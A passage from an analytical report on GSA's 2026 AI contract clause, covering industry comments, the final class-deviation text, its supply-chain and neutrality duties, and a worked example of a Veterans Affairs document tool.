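The terms on foreign AI were still demanding. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* summarises them as guarding against foreign control of a model and against any foreign government forcing the disclosure of U.S. government data. A model run from an allied country could fail the second requirement, because most governments can order companies on their territory to hand over information.

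### Industry's objections

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members make a significant share of sales through GSA contracts, submitted one of the most detailed responses. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that several duties assumed the contractor owned and operated the model. Most contractors use or integrate a model developed by someone else, so they cannot guarantee its neutrality, stop the developer's staff from reading prompts or make the model reveal its intermediate steps.

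The Coalition proposed a safe harbour that would protect a contractor from liability if it failed to comply because a commercial developer refused to change its terms or disclose information. The Coalition's members would benefit from lighter duties, but the argument does not depend on their interests, since penalising a small seller does not change a large developer's terms. However, a complete safe harbour would make government data no safer and give sellers less reason to look for a developer with better terms.

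The Coalition also objected to the exclusion for models "embedded in" common products. Many products send text to a model on another company's servers, and these might not qualify even if they posed the same risk as a product with a built-in model. The comparison is weak for data protection, because sending the text gives another company access to it.

The Coalition had a stronger case on ownership. The draft gave the government ownership of every output "regardless of whether such output incorporates or is derived from Background Data". If a company's tool copied a paragraph from the company's template library into a letter, the government would own the letter and arguably the paragraph.

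Other trade groups also focused on supply chains. The Professional Services Council (PSC 2026) welcomed the narrower licence but called the flow-down duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. The software industry group BSA wanted the clause to apply only to model developers. It argued that companies providing services built on a model probably could not comply without building custom systems for the government. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

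### The final text

GSA released the final clause on 28 September as a class deviation. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency received more than 75 comments over the summer. A spokesperson said GSA was using the comments to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify duties and make the clause more workable for commercial companies.

The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), covered products include chatbots, AI agents and document or productivity tools that use a language model, if the model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause normally does not cover a consultancy's internal chatbot, an exclusion the Coalition had requested. The Coalition had also wanted a broad exemption for AI features in commercial products,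 but GSA instead named document tools among the covered products.

GSA accepted much of the argument about ownership. Background data now includes material that a company develops independently of the contract, even after award, and the definition of government-owned outputs excludes the underlying background data.

The duties that flow down to a supplier now depend on whether it handles government data. Nvidia had argued in its comments that obligations should follow "the data, not the model's authorship". The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. It must make "best efforts" to vet its suppliers, report material violations within 72 hours, and show compliance through flow-down terms, suppliers' written assurances and records of its checks.

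Contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control terms down for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Models with only public weights are not exempt. Few developers of leading models publish their training data, so the exception will help more with software libraries than with models.

The neutrality rules changed most. GSA dropped the duty to ensure compliance with the "unbiased AI principles" and now requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts. Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who welcomed the change because she considered the earlier requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

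Agencies can still request documents on how a company tests for compliance with the principles, and can run their own tests for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said this phrase could mean very different things to different people. The government can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the company fixed the performance problem. Vendors may therefore face more risk from an official's private judgement about ideology than from the softer duty to make reasonable efforts.

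### In force, but not yet a permanent regulation

Contracting officers could use the final clause as soon as GSA released it, and from 19 October they had to include it in new contracts that it covers. They can also add it to existing contracts. The deviation remains policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, for which the agency has given no dates. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described the clause on 27 November as a deviation with rulemaking to follow.

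GSA planned to add the clause to Schedule contracts through Refresh 34 on 6 November, but by early December no public source had confirmed that it had done so. Even if GSA kept to that date, contractors given the usual 60 days would have until 5 January 2027 to accept, so some existing Schedule contracts could still lack the clause.

No other agency is known to have adopted the clause as its own. In March, Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* predicted that it might become a template for other agencies and eventually enter the FAR and DFARS. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports a separate push for government-wide rules on how agencies use AI to evaluate bids. Zava recommends that private buyers copy the clause's structure, which combines notice of a model change with access to the replacement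 and testing by the buyer.

### An example: a document tool for Veterans Affairs

Suppose a company with 200 employees sells the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) a tool that summarises benefit claims and drafts letters. The VA places a $400,000 order through the company's Schedule contract, which includes the new clause. The tool sends each claim file to a large developer's model under a standard business subscription. The developer keeps prompts for 30 days, lets its staff read prompts flagged by its abuse filters, and gives 14 days' notice before retiring a model.

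Under the June draft, the company could have argued that its document tool was a common commercial product, like a word processor. The final clause covers the VA's purchase because the tool uses a language model. The developer counts as a subcontractor because it handles VA data, even if it does not know about the order.

The table sorts the main duties by who can meet them. It uses the October wording for the duty on factual answers and follows the June draft for the others.

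| Duty | What the company can do alone | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the models used | Name the model and developer | Nothing more |
| Disclose changes made to comply with foreign rules | Report its own settings | An answer about the underlying model |
| Do not train on VA data | Keep the data out of its own development work | A binding promise not to train on prompts |
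| Limit human access and delete data at the end | Control its own staff and storage | Limits on staff review, and proof of deletion |
| Report incidents within 72 hours of discovery | Report those it finds | Prompt warning of incidents on the developer's servers |
| Give 30 days' notice of a planned model change | Announce changes to its own software | More than 14 days' notice |
| Make answers traceable | Record which pages the tool retrieved | A summary of the model's intermediate steps |
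| Make reasonable efforts towards factual answers | Write careful instructions and test the results | Suitable training of the model |

Some of these gaps may be manageable. The October text lets security and support providers see government data "only to the extent necessary", which might cover a limited review of flagged prompts. Many business subscriptions already promise not to train on customers' data. The notice period is harder to manage because, if the developer gives exactly 14 days' notice, the company will tell the VA at least 16 days late, however quickly it acts.

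The company's best protection is a written assurance from the developer. If the developer signs one and breaks it, the company can at least show that it checked. If the developer refuses, the company has to decide whether it can still use the model under its own "best efforts" obligation. It should not tell the VA that it complies when it knows the developer does not, because a false statement could lead to a claim under the False Claims Act.

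If the VA terminated the order for cause, the final clause would cap the company's liability for the cost of decommissioning the model at 25 per cent of the order, or $100,000. The cap applies only to that cost, so the company would still lose the rest of the order and could find it harder to win the next one.

Like the maker of the Army's repair-manual tool, the company could switch to a government cloud service or host an open-weight model itself. If the company hosted the model, the model's developer would handle no VA data and would no longer count as a subcontractor, so the company would not need the developer's cooperation on storage, staff access or incidents. The foreign-control terms would still apply to the model.
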